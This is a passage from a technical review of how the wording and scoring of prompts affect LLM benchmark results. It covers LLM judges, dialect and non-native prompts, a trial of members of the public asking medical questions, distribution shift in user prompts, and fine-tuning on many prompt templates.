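On the multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues changed both the scoring method and what was scored. The model doesn't write an answer under log-likelihood scoring, whereas the judge scores a written one. Part of the improvement may come from letting the model write its answer, and scoring the same written answers with simple matching software would show how much. The judge's rankings were also more stable on NarrativeQA, which is a cleaner comparison because both methods score written answers.

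The effect also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7b-chat, where scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

The choice of judge made little difference on ARC-Challenge, except when Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own answers. The standard deviation of its scores across templates was then 2.0 points, four times the 0.5 points found when GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers.

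### What the human grades show

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of scoring. To check the judge, they had three students grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompt templates, and used the majority grade. The answers came from Gemma-2 on the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini on the others.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same grade on all 12 templates | Brittleness score |
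|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% | 0.22 |
| OpenbookQA | 80% | 0.25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% | 0.30 |
| NarrativeQA | 66% | 0.25 |
| MATH | 68% | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA | 88% | 0.19 |

Hua and colleagues take these results as further evidence that templates have minimal impact. But on 27% of the 300 questions, the model was right under at least one template and wrong under another. Such changes can cancel out in a template's average accuracy.

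The brittleness scores, the share of variance that arises within questions, follow from the agreement figures that Hua and colleagues report. They use Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 minus the observed rate of disagreement between templates divided by the rate expected by chance. For right-or-wrong grades and $n$ templates, this gives

$$\text{brittleness}=(1-\kappa)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

On GPQA Diamond, kappa was 0.67, so 30% of the variance in correctness arose within questions. That share is not minimal, though it is smaller than the roughly one half that Brittlebench found for most open models.

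A single user would notice less variation than the figures for all 12 templates suggest. The chance that two randomly chosen templates get different grades on the same question is $(1-\kappa)\times 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's average accuracy. This chance is at most 16% for GPQA Diamond and 11% for SimpleQA. It is about 4% for ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2 is right about 90% of the time.

Grading errors could explain some of the flips. Each student graded 3,600 answers in about six hours, or one every six seconds. If 1% of the final grades were wrong at random, about 11% of the questions that a model always got right would appear to flip.

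On GPQA Diamond, though, the students' final grades differed from the judge's on at most about seven of the 600 answers. Even if the students were wrong in all of these cases and each mistake created a flip on a different question, 17 of the 24 flipped questions would remain. The NarrativeQA figure is much less reliable. The students often disagreed with each other and with the judge, probably because a short answer about a story can be partly right, so grading errors could account for many of the flips there.

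Some flips may also be random variation between runs. Hua and colleagues don't report rerunning identical prompts, so this can't be ruled out. Greedy decoding doesn't always prevent such variation. Messing cites tests in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine points between runs. On MATH, the templates also came with different worked examples, so the wording wasn't the only thing that changed.

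Hua and colleagues' results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. With a better scorer, average accuracy varied much less across templates, but whether the model got a particular question right still often depended on the template.

### Which findings could be artefacts?

The scoring argument applies most clearly to studies that compare templates and accept answers in only one form. Sclar and colleagues' stereotype task is an example, since deleting the same colons raised accuracy under one scoring method and lowered it under another. The argument also applies to the Brittlebench results in which quotation marks lowered a model's accuracy to below chance.

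Scoring against an answer key doesn't explain the results on RobustAlpacaEval, which used a judge instead. Llama-2-7b-chat gave substantively different answers to two wordings of the same prompt, calling an email likely spam in one answer and harmless in the other.

Noise in the judge's scores could still widen the gap between the best and worst wordings. If equally good answers get scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest and lowest of eleven scores will be about 16 points apart on average, assuming a normal distribution. Removing that noise would shrink Llama-2-70b-chat's gap only from 45 points to about 43. This is because the variances of independent sources add up, so the model's standard deviation would fall only from 15.6 to 14.8. Judge noise would need a standard deviation of about 11 points to account for half of the variance.

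Noise on that scale is possible. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in single judge scores to differences between repeated gradings of the same question. RobustAlpacaEval probably has less of this noise because it uses the judge's probability that one answer is better rather than a single randomly sampled verdict, but we can't tell how much less without repeated gradings.

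### Judges are sensitive to wording too

A judge is also a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on how the tester words the instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO".

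Each judge was given every item under two wordings and then given the same prompts again. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of rewording as how much less often a judge gave the same judgment across the two wordings than across repeats of the same prompt. They left out results where a judge gave the same judgment on fewer than 90% of repeats, because a judge that is already inconsistent can look insensitive to wording.

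| Decision | Average agreement lost |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Say whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Pick the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of repeats but only 79.2% when the instruction changed. Most of the changes in coherence ratings were by a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the average loss in consistency fell from 18.1 to 7.4 percentage points. A two-way choice can hide small changes in a judge's ratings, but it is the safer format for a tester who only needs to know whether an answer is right.

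Bellibatlu and colleagues count a loss of more than two points as a meaningful effect. After allowing for the tendency of judges from the same company to behave alike, they could establish a loss that large only for coherence and factual correctness. Their sample contains no OpenAI models, so it doesn't cover RobustAlpacaEval's judge. No one independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing.

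That check matters because Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly over a faulty instruction. The instruction asked whether a response contained errors, while the others asked whether it was correct. A judge that answered both questions correctly had to give opposite answers, which the software counted as inconsistent.

JudgeSense's judges had no reference answer, so their task was harder than that of Hua and colleagues' judge, which compared each answer with the right one. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) supplied reference answers and asked judges to rate correctness from 1 to 5 under five wordings. Kappa across the wordings averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. In a separate test that repeated identical prompts, the average was 0.89. A 4 and a 5 counted as complete disagreement,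 so these figures may exaggerate the problem for a judge that only decides whether an answer matches.

Changing the judge's instructions also changed which model ranked first. On the reading test SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and a Qwen model from first to fourth. Each run had only 100 questions, so a few changed verdicts can reorder models with similar scores.

This doesn't undermine Hua and colleagues' comparison of templates. They kept the judge's instructions the same for all the templates in a benchmark, so a stricter instruction would tend to lower every template's score. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that differences in strictness between judges are the largest source of variance in benchmark scores. These differences largely cancel out if the same judge grades every wording, but not if someone compares two studies that used different judges.

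### How to separate the sources

A tester can separate the effects of scoring, randomness and wording by grading the same saved answers in several ways:

1. Take about 200 questions with known answers and ten checked wordings of each. Run every wording three times and save the complete responses. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also uses three runs.
2. Grade every response with the conventional software and with a judge that sees the reference answer. Keep the judge's instructions fixed and ask only whether the answer is right.
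3. Have the judge grade a random sample of about 500 responses again, once with identical instructions and once with reworded ones.
4. Have people grade some of the responses on which the software and the judge disagree, and some on which they agree, without showing them the prompt's wording.

The tester then calculates how often pairs of the judge's verdicts disagree. The percentages below are invented.

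| Verdicts compared | Disagreement | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Same response, graded twice | 2% | Judge's randomness |
| Two runs of the same wording | 6% | Judge's and model's randomness |
| Two wordings of the same question | 11% | Judge's and model's randomness, wording |

Subtracting each row from the next attributes 2 points to the judge's randomness, 4 to the model's and 5 to the wording.

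Repeating the calculation with the software's verdicts shows how much of the variation depends on the form of the answer. If wording then accounts for 14 points instead of 5, the other 9 come from answers that the software and the judge score differently. The human grades help show which is right. If the judge's verdicts change much more often under reworded instructions than under identical ones, the tester should also repeat the whole analysis with the second set of instructions.

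Open-ended requests have no reference answer, so the tester has to rely on judges and should use more than one. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for about 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% compared with a single grading, but required nine times as many gradings. Using five prompts and eight repeats with the same three judges cut it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many gradings.

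## How real users' prompts differ from test paraphrases

Most of the studies so far used a language model to reword complete, clearly written prompts. Real prompts vary in ways that such a model tends to remove. People write in dialects and second languages, misspell words, paste in whole documents and leave out details the model needs. A good paraphrase keeps all the information in the original, but two people with the same problem rarely mention the same facts.

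Human prompts also vary far more in length. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations, and collected about a million. The average prompt was 296 tokens long, with a standard deviation of 1,609, presumably because some users pasted in long texts. In Alpaca, a training set with model-written prompts, the average was 20 tokens and the standard deviation was 15.

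Models that simulate users are more polite and helpful than real users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained words like "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of real users' messages. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers also gave more specific information than real ones and complained less, which makes the test easier. In *TRACER* (2026), a lack of human imperfections, such as typos and unfinished sentences, was a reason for judging customers simulated by Gemini and Doubao models non-human in 94% to 99% of cases.

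Paraphrasing a prompt is easier than inventing one because the rewriter can start from something a person wrote. But a rewriter that habitually writes tidy prompts will miss the messy versions real users write, even if it produces ten paraphrases.

### Dialect and fluency

Some tests automatically convert standard English questions into a dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions models got right in standard English and asked them again in other varieties of English. In Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU. This method exaggerates the effect, because a model starts with a perfect score on the chosen questions and random changes in its answers can only lower it. The drops across all questions were smaller.

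Automatically converted text is also a weak substitute for text written by people who speak the dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often make grammatical mistakes in African American English and reinforce stereotypes. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six dialects compared dialogues from a leading earlier conversion method with those from a new one that linguists helped design, and preferred the new versions in about 99% of cases. Models may therefore lose some accuracy on converted questions because the conversion is poor.

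Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, had 124 native and non-native English speakers write more than 12,000 prompts, or about 13 for each test item. In a typical classification task, the writers saw a description of the task and the answer the prompt should lead to, and wrote the rest in their own words. In another task, they wrote food reviews to match a given rating, which the model then had to work out. The table shows the models' accuracy.

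| Model | Objective tasks, native | Objective tasks, non-native | Food reviews, native | Food reviews, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87% | 87% | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 75% | 79% |

Native speakers had an advantage of at most about a point on the objective tasks, but non-native speakers did better on the reviews with every model. GPT-4o's mistakes on native speakers' reviews were more often too positive, perhaps because those writers put their complaints more mildly.

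These small gaps could be much larger for beginners in English. Most of the non-native writers rated their English at the two highest levels of the European scale, and the researchers removed prompts whose writers had misunderstood the task.

Telling Claude 3 Sonnet that a user was not a native English speaker lowered its accuracy more than the user's own English did. When Reusens and colleagues told the model to respond as if to a non-native speaker, its accuracy on non-native speakers' prompts fell from 87% to 63%, partly because it answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. Its accuracy on native speakers' prompts was also 63% when the researchers falsely labelled the writers as non-native. A developer who adds such a label to help non-native speakers could therefore make the product worse for them.

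In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) covered a much wider range of fluency. They took real Chinese prompts for writing tasks and had Qwen3-32B translate each one into English at several skill levels. The instructions set a level from 1 to 4 for each of five qualities: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (including spelling and punctuation). They then ran 5,000 of the translations on 34 open models. They had an LLM grade the answers on a five-point scale and gave it a fluent translation of each prompt to show what the user had wanted.

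Each one-level improvement in a quality raised the grade by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Going from the bottom level to the top on one quality would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues estimate that a model ten times as large scores 0.21 points higher.

They conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities such as organisation and vocabulary. Their results support this for the style of the answers. Models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but poorly organised prompts tended to get more poorly organised answers. For the quality of the answers, though, mechanics had one of the two largest effects, so a user with poor spelling can expect a slightly less useful answer.

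Content had the other large effect, and part of that effect may have little to do with English. At the lowest content level, the instructions asked for ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". A model can't recover details the translator left out, however well it handles second-language writing. Zhou and colleagues found little link between the instructed levels and how well the translations kept the meaning. But human raters scored the translations only 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the meaning, so some details probably went missing.

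The mistakes in these prompts also come from a model imitating a learner. Reusens and colleagues used more authentic prompts, but these cover a narrow range of fluency. Zhou and colleagues covered a wide range with synthetic prompts. Neither study measures how the newest commercial models respond to actual beginners.

### Members of the public with medical questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people decide for themselves what to tell a model. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine it was their own. Each person had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever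 they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

When the models received the full description, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. When people used the same models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, and fewer than 34.5% of the final answers included one. People without an assigned model included a relevant condition more often. The groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care.

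Users often left important details out of their first message. Bean and colleagues found this in 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they were likely to get.

More information was lost afterwards. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and users weren't much better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Prompt wording doesn't explain this part of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%, so the fall as a whole doesn't measure prompt sensitivity.

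Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. This looks like a failure of resilience in the narrow sense. Bean and colleagues don't report rerunning the messages, so the difference could be random variation rather than an effect of the wording, though the advice to the second person would have been just as dangerous either way.

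The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The scenarios that were easier for simulated patients weren't easier for people, so subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated patients' scores would not have predicted people's scores.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users. The participants were also working from written descriptions of someone else's symptoms. People who are ill might describe their own symptoms more fully, or less clearly because they are frightened.

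### When the prompt leaves something open

Many real prompts are underspecified, meaning they leave out something the right answer depends on. For example, the answer to "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" is yes for most adults, but it may well be no for someone who takes blood thinners.

When a prompt leaves out requirements, models often guess them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this with 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, using prompts that stated only some of them and checking which ones the output met. The models often met unstated requirements, but not consistently, and their performance on these was more likely to get worse after a model update than their performance on stated ones. Stating every requirement in one prompt didn't solve the problem, because the models struggled to follow such long instructions.

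Underspecified prompts complicate measures of resilience, which assume that every wording of a question has the same right answer. If two users ask the same medical question but only one mentions blood thinners, a good model should answer them differently. A tester who counts the difference as a flip penalises the model for reading the prompt properly.

For these prompts, resilience means that users with the same need end up with the same suitable help, even if their first messages differ. A model can achieve this by asking for the missing detail or by giving a conditional answer, such as "yes, unless you take blood thinners or have had a stomach ulcer", which works even when nobody is there to reply.

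Asking the user a question is worthwhile when guessing would waste more of their time, on average, than answering would take. Suppose a model writing a report has a 10% chance of guessing the wrong audience, and a wrong guess would mean an hour of rewriting for the user. Guessing then wastes six minutes on average, while answering a question takes a few seconds. If the user wants a synonym, the model should just suggest one, because the user can easily ask again.

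Models have tended to ask users too few questions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an analysis of conversation logs in which people were 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions. The paper also cites a study in which software agents fixed more bugs when they could get missing information from the user, but had trouble noticing that anything was missing.

Most tests discourage models from asking clarifying questions, because they grade the first reply against an answer key and a question scores zero. A fairer test would give the missing facts to a human or simulated user, let the model ask for them, and grade the final answer. It would also count the questions, because a model that always asks many of them is consistent but tiresome to use. Ideally a human would answer them, since simulated users may volunteer details that real users would leave out.

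### Prompts from other users, places and months

A developer also needs to know whether a model that works for its present users will work for new ones, which is the broader reading of "diverse prompts". Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested this with a method they call LENS. They took 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, each with the answer an OpenAI model had given, and divided them in three ways:

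- **Time:** twelve equal periods, which they call months.
- **User group:** eight groups, based on when a user first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Place:** nine cities, states or regions, including California, Moscow and Tokyo.

From these they made 192 pairs of training and test data. In one pair, the training prompts came from Tokyo and the test prompts came from California. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 tuned models. GPT-4o then compared each tuned model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the target group's own prompts.

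They also used MAUVE to measure how different the prompts were. MAUVE compares how often different kinds of text appear in two collections and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the collections look alike. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to rival | Beat rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
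| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The study's summary describes "large performance drops (73% average loss)". This figure is the average of the three loss rates, not a 73% drop in quality. A model could lose almost every comparison by a small margin and still be nearly as useful as its rival. Seegmiller and Preum also give the loss rate between user groups as 88% in places, but it is 87.2% in their full results.

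The training answers came from two OpenAI models, which could have distorted the comparison. GPT-3.5 generated about 76% of WildChat's answers and GPT-4 the rest, but GPT-4 became the more common source from January 2024. Late adopters' prompts would therefore tend to have better answers than early adopters'. Seegmiller and Preum don't describe correcting for this.

But differences in the quality of training answers can't explain the high loss rates between user groups and places, because the study compares every pair in both directions. If the late adopters' training answers were better, the model trained on them should also win many comparisons on early adopters' prompts, where it is the outsider. Outsiders won only 1% or 2% of the time, with little variation between pairs.

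The comparison over time runs in only one direction, because the rival model is always trained on later prompts as well. The gap is small (44% of comparisons lost and 37% won), and better answers from GPT-4 could explain some or all of it.

The results for user groups and places are so lopsided that they need another explanation. A few prolific people may dominate some of the groups. Seegmiller and Preum's examples from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about college sport, and their examples from Massachusetts include several for "vividly detailed" stories. They removed exact duplicates, but a rival trained on a user's earlier prompts could still have an advantage on very similar later prompts from the same user. The study would then mostly show the benefit of training on the same person's prompts.

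Comparing two models trained on separate samples from the same group, as a control, would help to settle this. They should win about equally often, and if they didn't, something would be wrong with the comparison. Seegmiller and Preum used random samples as a baseline for MAUVE but report no such baseline for the loss rates. They also don't mention swapping the order of the two answers, although LLM judges can favour whichever comes first.

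Their reading of 90 pairs of prompts shows more clearly what changes. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. One from the fourth month just asks for sentences with the word "impartial", while one from the ninth gives detailed rules for writing prompts for an image generator. Heavy users often reused a template. One prompt from Paris was in French, so the filter for English had missed some non-English prompts, which probably widened the differences between places.

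WildChat is an imperfect sample of how people use chatbots. Its users found a free service on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and agreed to let others read their conversations. In a sample of its English conversations, 62% were about creative writing or help with writing, and only 7% were about coding. The dataset also identifies people only by internet address, so some of LENS's "late adopters" may have been early adopters whose address had changed.

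*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats results about individual users in a larger release of WildChat with caution for the same reason. That release also has huge traffic spikes in its later months, and much of that traffic is apparently not real conversation, so the analysis stops at September 2024.

The LENS results are a good reason to test a model on prompts from the people it will serve. They don't reliably predict how much worse a model will do with new users, partly because they come from fairly small models, each fine-tuned on at most 10,000 prompts. Commercial chatbots are trained on far more varied data and may adapt to new users more easily.

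### Building a representative test set

A developer with an existing product can start from its own logs, with users' permission. It should sample users first, then take one or two prompts from each. If ten people send 1,000 prompts each and 990 people send ten each, about half of a random sample of prompts would come from 1% of the users. A model that handled those heavy users' templates well would then look better than most people find it.

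Averaging over prompts and averaging over users give different results, and both are useful. The average over prompts shows how often the product gives a good answer, while the average over users, which counts each person equally, shows how well it serves a typical user.

The sample should include enough people from each important group, even if some groups are small. Useful divisions include first language, dialect, region, task, device and how long someone has used the product. The developer can then weight each group's average score $\bar{s}_g$ by its share $w_g$ of the intended users:

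$$\text{overall score}=\sum_g w_g\,\bar{s}_g$$

For example, a model might score 85% for fluent writers and 70% for less fluent ones. If 10% of the test prompts come from less fluent writers, the unweighted score is 83.5%. If they make up 40% of actual users, the correct figure is 79%. The developer should also publish the separate group scores, because an overall score can hide a large gap between them.

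Small samples can't reliably measure differences in accuracy between groups of users. With one prompt per person and accuracy around 80%, a test needs about 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference.

Weighting can't make up for people who aren't in the logs. People who got poor answers may have stopped using the product, and those who stayed may have learned what kind of prompt works. The developer therefore needs to recruit some people who have never used the product. The sample also needs regular updates, because users' prompts change over time.

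Logs rarely contain the same request from many people, so developers need to collect prompts separately to measure sensitivity to wording. They can describe a need to at least ten people from different groups and ask each to write a prompt for it. The description should contain more facts than necessary, as in the medical trial, so that the writers have to choose what to mention. It should not include a ready-made question, because people will copy it.

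The scores form the same grid as before, but each column now holds prompts that people wrote. To grade the answers fairly, the tester needs to mark which prompts leave out an essential fact and, for those, accept a sensible question or conditional answer. Comparing scores among the complete prompts then measures sensitivity to wording, and comparing them with scores on the incomplete prompts shows how well the model handles missing information.

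## Training on many wordings of the same task

The simplest way to make a model more resilient is to show it many wordings of each task during instruction tuning. For a dataset of film reviews, the developer uses several templates instead of one, so the same review might follow "Did the critic like this film?" or "Label the sentiment of this text". The correct response is the same each time, so the model can't do well by linking that response to one phrasing.

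Sadrieh traces the idea to FLAN and T0, two instruction-tuning projects from 2022 that used hand-written templates. Writing templates by hand is slow, so later researchers had language models write them. Some generated new wordings of existing tasks, which fits the narrow reading of "diverse prompts". Others generated new tasks to widen the range of requests, which is closer to the broad reading.

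### Four hundred generated prompts for one task

In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write prompts for each task, sometimes giving them human-written examples to imitate. They trained on 400 of the prompts and kept another 50 for testing.

PAFT picks a prompt at random, uses it for a few training steps (four by default), and then picks another. By default it goes through the data three times, so the model trains on each question with up to three prompts. This takes no more steps than three passes with a single prompt.

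Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately for each task and tried every version on the same 50 test prompts. The table gives averages over five tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

| Prompt used in training | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| The prompt with the highest accuracy on the training data | 80.3% | 3.6 points |
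| One prompt chosen by a search method, ZOPO | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| 400 prompts (PAFT, default settings) | 87.5% | 1.3 points |

The paper's main results combine different PAFT settings for different tests, but this has little effect on the averages. Most of the benefit came from the first ten or so prompts.

The model probably learned, in part, how to present its answer. Before training, it scored 45% on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, where guessing would score 50%. It must often have failed to give either option in a form the software could read. The PAFT models also finished the tests in about an hour on average, while the models trained on one prompt took more than four hours. Wei and colleagues attribute this to shorter answers.

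These results are encouraging for a developer who fine-tunes a model for one known task. But the test prompts came from the same ten models as the training prompts, and the tasks were the same too. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would handle prompts from real users, or whether it would become less sensitive to wording on other tasks.

### The same idea on unfamiliar tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) investigated the second question in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained models on 48 datasets, covering tasks such as question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis, and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The training data included neither the test tasks nor their templates.

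The templates came from PromptSource, a public collection written by people. In one test, the model reads that someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked and has to choose between two causes, a whispering couple and a tall person in front. One template asks for the best option, and another presents the same choice as an exercise. The researchers checked the templates by hand and removed those that didn't fit the data or that changed the task.

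They used four base models that had not been instruction-tuned in this way before: Qwen3-0.6B, Llama3.2-1B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. They trained every weight in the two small models. For the 8B models they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so it needs fewer computing resources.

During training, a model learns from a batch of examples at a time. The software works out how to change each weight to make the correct responses more probable, and then adjusts the weights slightly. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared four ways of filling the batches:

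- Single template: each dataset has one template throughout.
- All shuffled: every example appears under every template, in random order.
- All in one batch: all the wordings of an example go into the same batch.
- One at a time: each batch uses only one template, and the same examples return later under the others.

The last schedule is modelled on PAFT, though PAFT doesn't repeat every example under every prompt.

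The main score is Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order. The table shows the score of the worst template for each dataset, averaged over the 11 datasets.

| Model | Single template | All shuffled | All in one batch | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.308 | 0.406 | 0.452 | 0.449 |
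| Llama3.2-1B | 0.210 | 0.310 | 0.379 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.416 | 0.485 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.519 | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.493 |

Training on several templates raised the worst score for three of the four models, and the two small models gained the most. The average score over all templates rose less, from 0.57 to about 0.60 across the four models.

Models trained on several templates also get more updates, because each example appears several times. To check how much this helped, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the small models on a single template for five passes instead of one. The worst score rose to 0.354 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.242 for Llama3.2-1B, so extra training accounts for roughly a third of the gain from the one-at-a-time schedule for Qwen and a fifth for Llama.

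All three schedules lowered Llama3.1-8B's worst score. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that the model had less room to improve because it already did well with one template, and that it learned most of what it could in the first 1,000 steps.

The drop may not be reliable, since a modest change in the training data turned it into a small gain in a similar experiment. In that experiment, described in Sadrieh's thesis, the models trained only on templates with the same answer text, so a template answered with "yes" wouldn't appear with one answered with "true". Llama3.1-8B had worst scores of 0.508 to 0.528 with several templates, compared with 0.483 to 0.509 in three runs with a single template.

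### Does it matter how the batches are filled?

Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that using one template per batch most reliably improves the score on the worst template, and that putting all the wordings of an example in one batch works less well. Their scores don't clearly support this. Putting all the wordings in one batch gives the higher worst score on three of the four models, and the two schedules' average worst scores across all four are nearly equal, at 0.441 and 0.442.

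The schedules rank differently again in Sadrieh's thesis. On Llama3.2-1B, using one template per batch did much better than putting all templates in one batch, with a worst score of 0.369 against 0.289, but on Qwen3-0.6B it did slightly worse. Sadrieh recommends shuffling everything, because this gave the highest average score of the three schedules on three of the four models.

Because the results vary so much, developers have little reason to choose anything more complicated than shuffling. Both studies give clearer evidence that training on several templates works better than training on one. Adding a training loss for consistency, covered in the next section, rarely improved on these schedules.

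Sadrieh and Štefánik report that, whatever the training method, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of the average score. Training on a single template left the 57% gap, while the three schedules with several templates left gaps of about 40% to 45%, averaged over the four models. On Llama3.1-8B alone, however, the gap was smaller with a single template (33%) than with several (36% to 41%).

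### Better answers or better-formed answers?

The small models' worst scores are so low that wrong choices alone can't easily explain them. A model that wrote one of the possible answers at random would be right about 42% of the time on these 11 tests, so its Rouge-L score would be at least about 0.42. Llama3.2-1B scored 0.210 on its worst templates after training on one wording, so it probably often wrote something that wasn't one of the possible answers. After training on several wordings, it may simply have done this less often.

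Results from a second scoring method, rank classification, support this explanation. Rank classification is a type of log-likelihood scoring, so the model doesn't write an answer and can't lose marks for the answer's form. With this scoring, the one-at-a-time schedule raised Llama3.2-1B's worst-template accuracy only from 40.3% to 41.8%, and Qwen3-0.6B's hardly changed, going from 42.9% to 42.8%.

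Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L because people use models to write answers, not to rank a list of options. That is a good reason to count badly formed answers as failures. They also argue that rank classification makes the differences between methods look smaller, which the thesis attributes to scores near the maximum. But Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was only about 50%, and guessing would give 42%. A model that has barely learned the test tasks makes few correct choices for a method to make more consistent.

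The small models most likely learned from the several templates to give an answer in the expected form under more wordings. This is useful, especially if another program has to read the answer. The results are much weaker evidence that the models became better at recognising when two wordings express the same question.

### More templates or better ones?

Sadrieh also varied the number of templates in the shuffled training of the two small models. Using all of a dataset's templates (6.3 on average) instead of one raised the worst score from 0.274 to 0.375 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.379 to 0.452 on Qwen3-0.6B. But Llama3.2-1B did better with two templates than with three, perhaps because the third was a poor one.

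Training on a single good template was not an adequate replacement for training on many. Sadrieh picked the template that had scored best for each dataset in an earlier run and trained on that alone. On Llama3.2-1B, this gave a lower average score than picking a template at random (0.449 against 0.494). On Qwen3-0.6B, training on the worst-scoring templates gave a slightly higher average than training on the best ones. The same template was best for both models on only about 30% of datasets.

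This fits the PAFT results, where the prompt with the highest accuracy on the training data was a worse choice than one a person had written. A developer with limited time would therefore do better to collect ten reasonable wordings than to search for the ideal one.

The gains are larger when the model is tested on new questions that use the tasks and templates from its training. In that setting, shuffled training raised Llama3.2-1B's worst score from 0.472 to 0.662 and cut the variance within questions by 58%. On unfamiliar tasks, it raised the worst score from 0.274 to 0.309 and cut the variance by 23%. This difference probably helps explain why PAFT's results, which come from the tasks used in training, look so much better than those in the later comparison. Models seem to learn how people word particular tasks more easily than they learn to ignore wording in general.

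### When wordings pull in different directions

To find out why the improvement was limited, Sadrieh and Štefánik looked at how each wording would change the model's weights. While training the two Llama models with all wordings in one batch, they calculated a separate gradient for each wording of the same examples. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how each weight should change to make the correct responses more probable.

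On 57% of the trainable weights in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions. Suppose that three wordings of a task would change one weight by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.7. Ordinary training takes the mean:

$$\frac{0.6+0.4-0.7}{3}=+0.1$$

Each of the three wordings produces a sizeable change, but the changes nearly cancel out. Over all the weights, the averaged update was 18% to 20% shorter than the separate gradients were on average.

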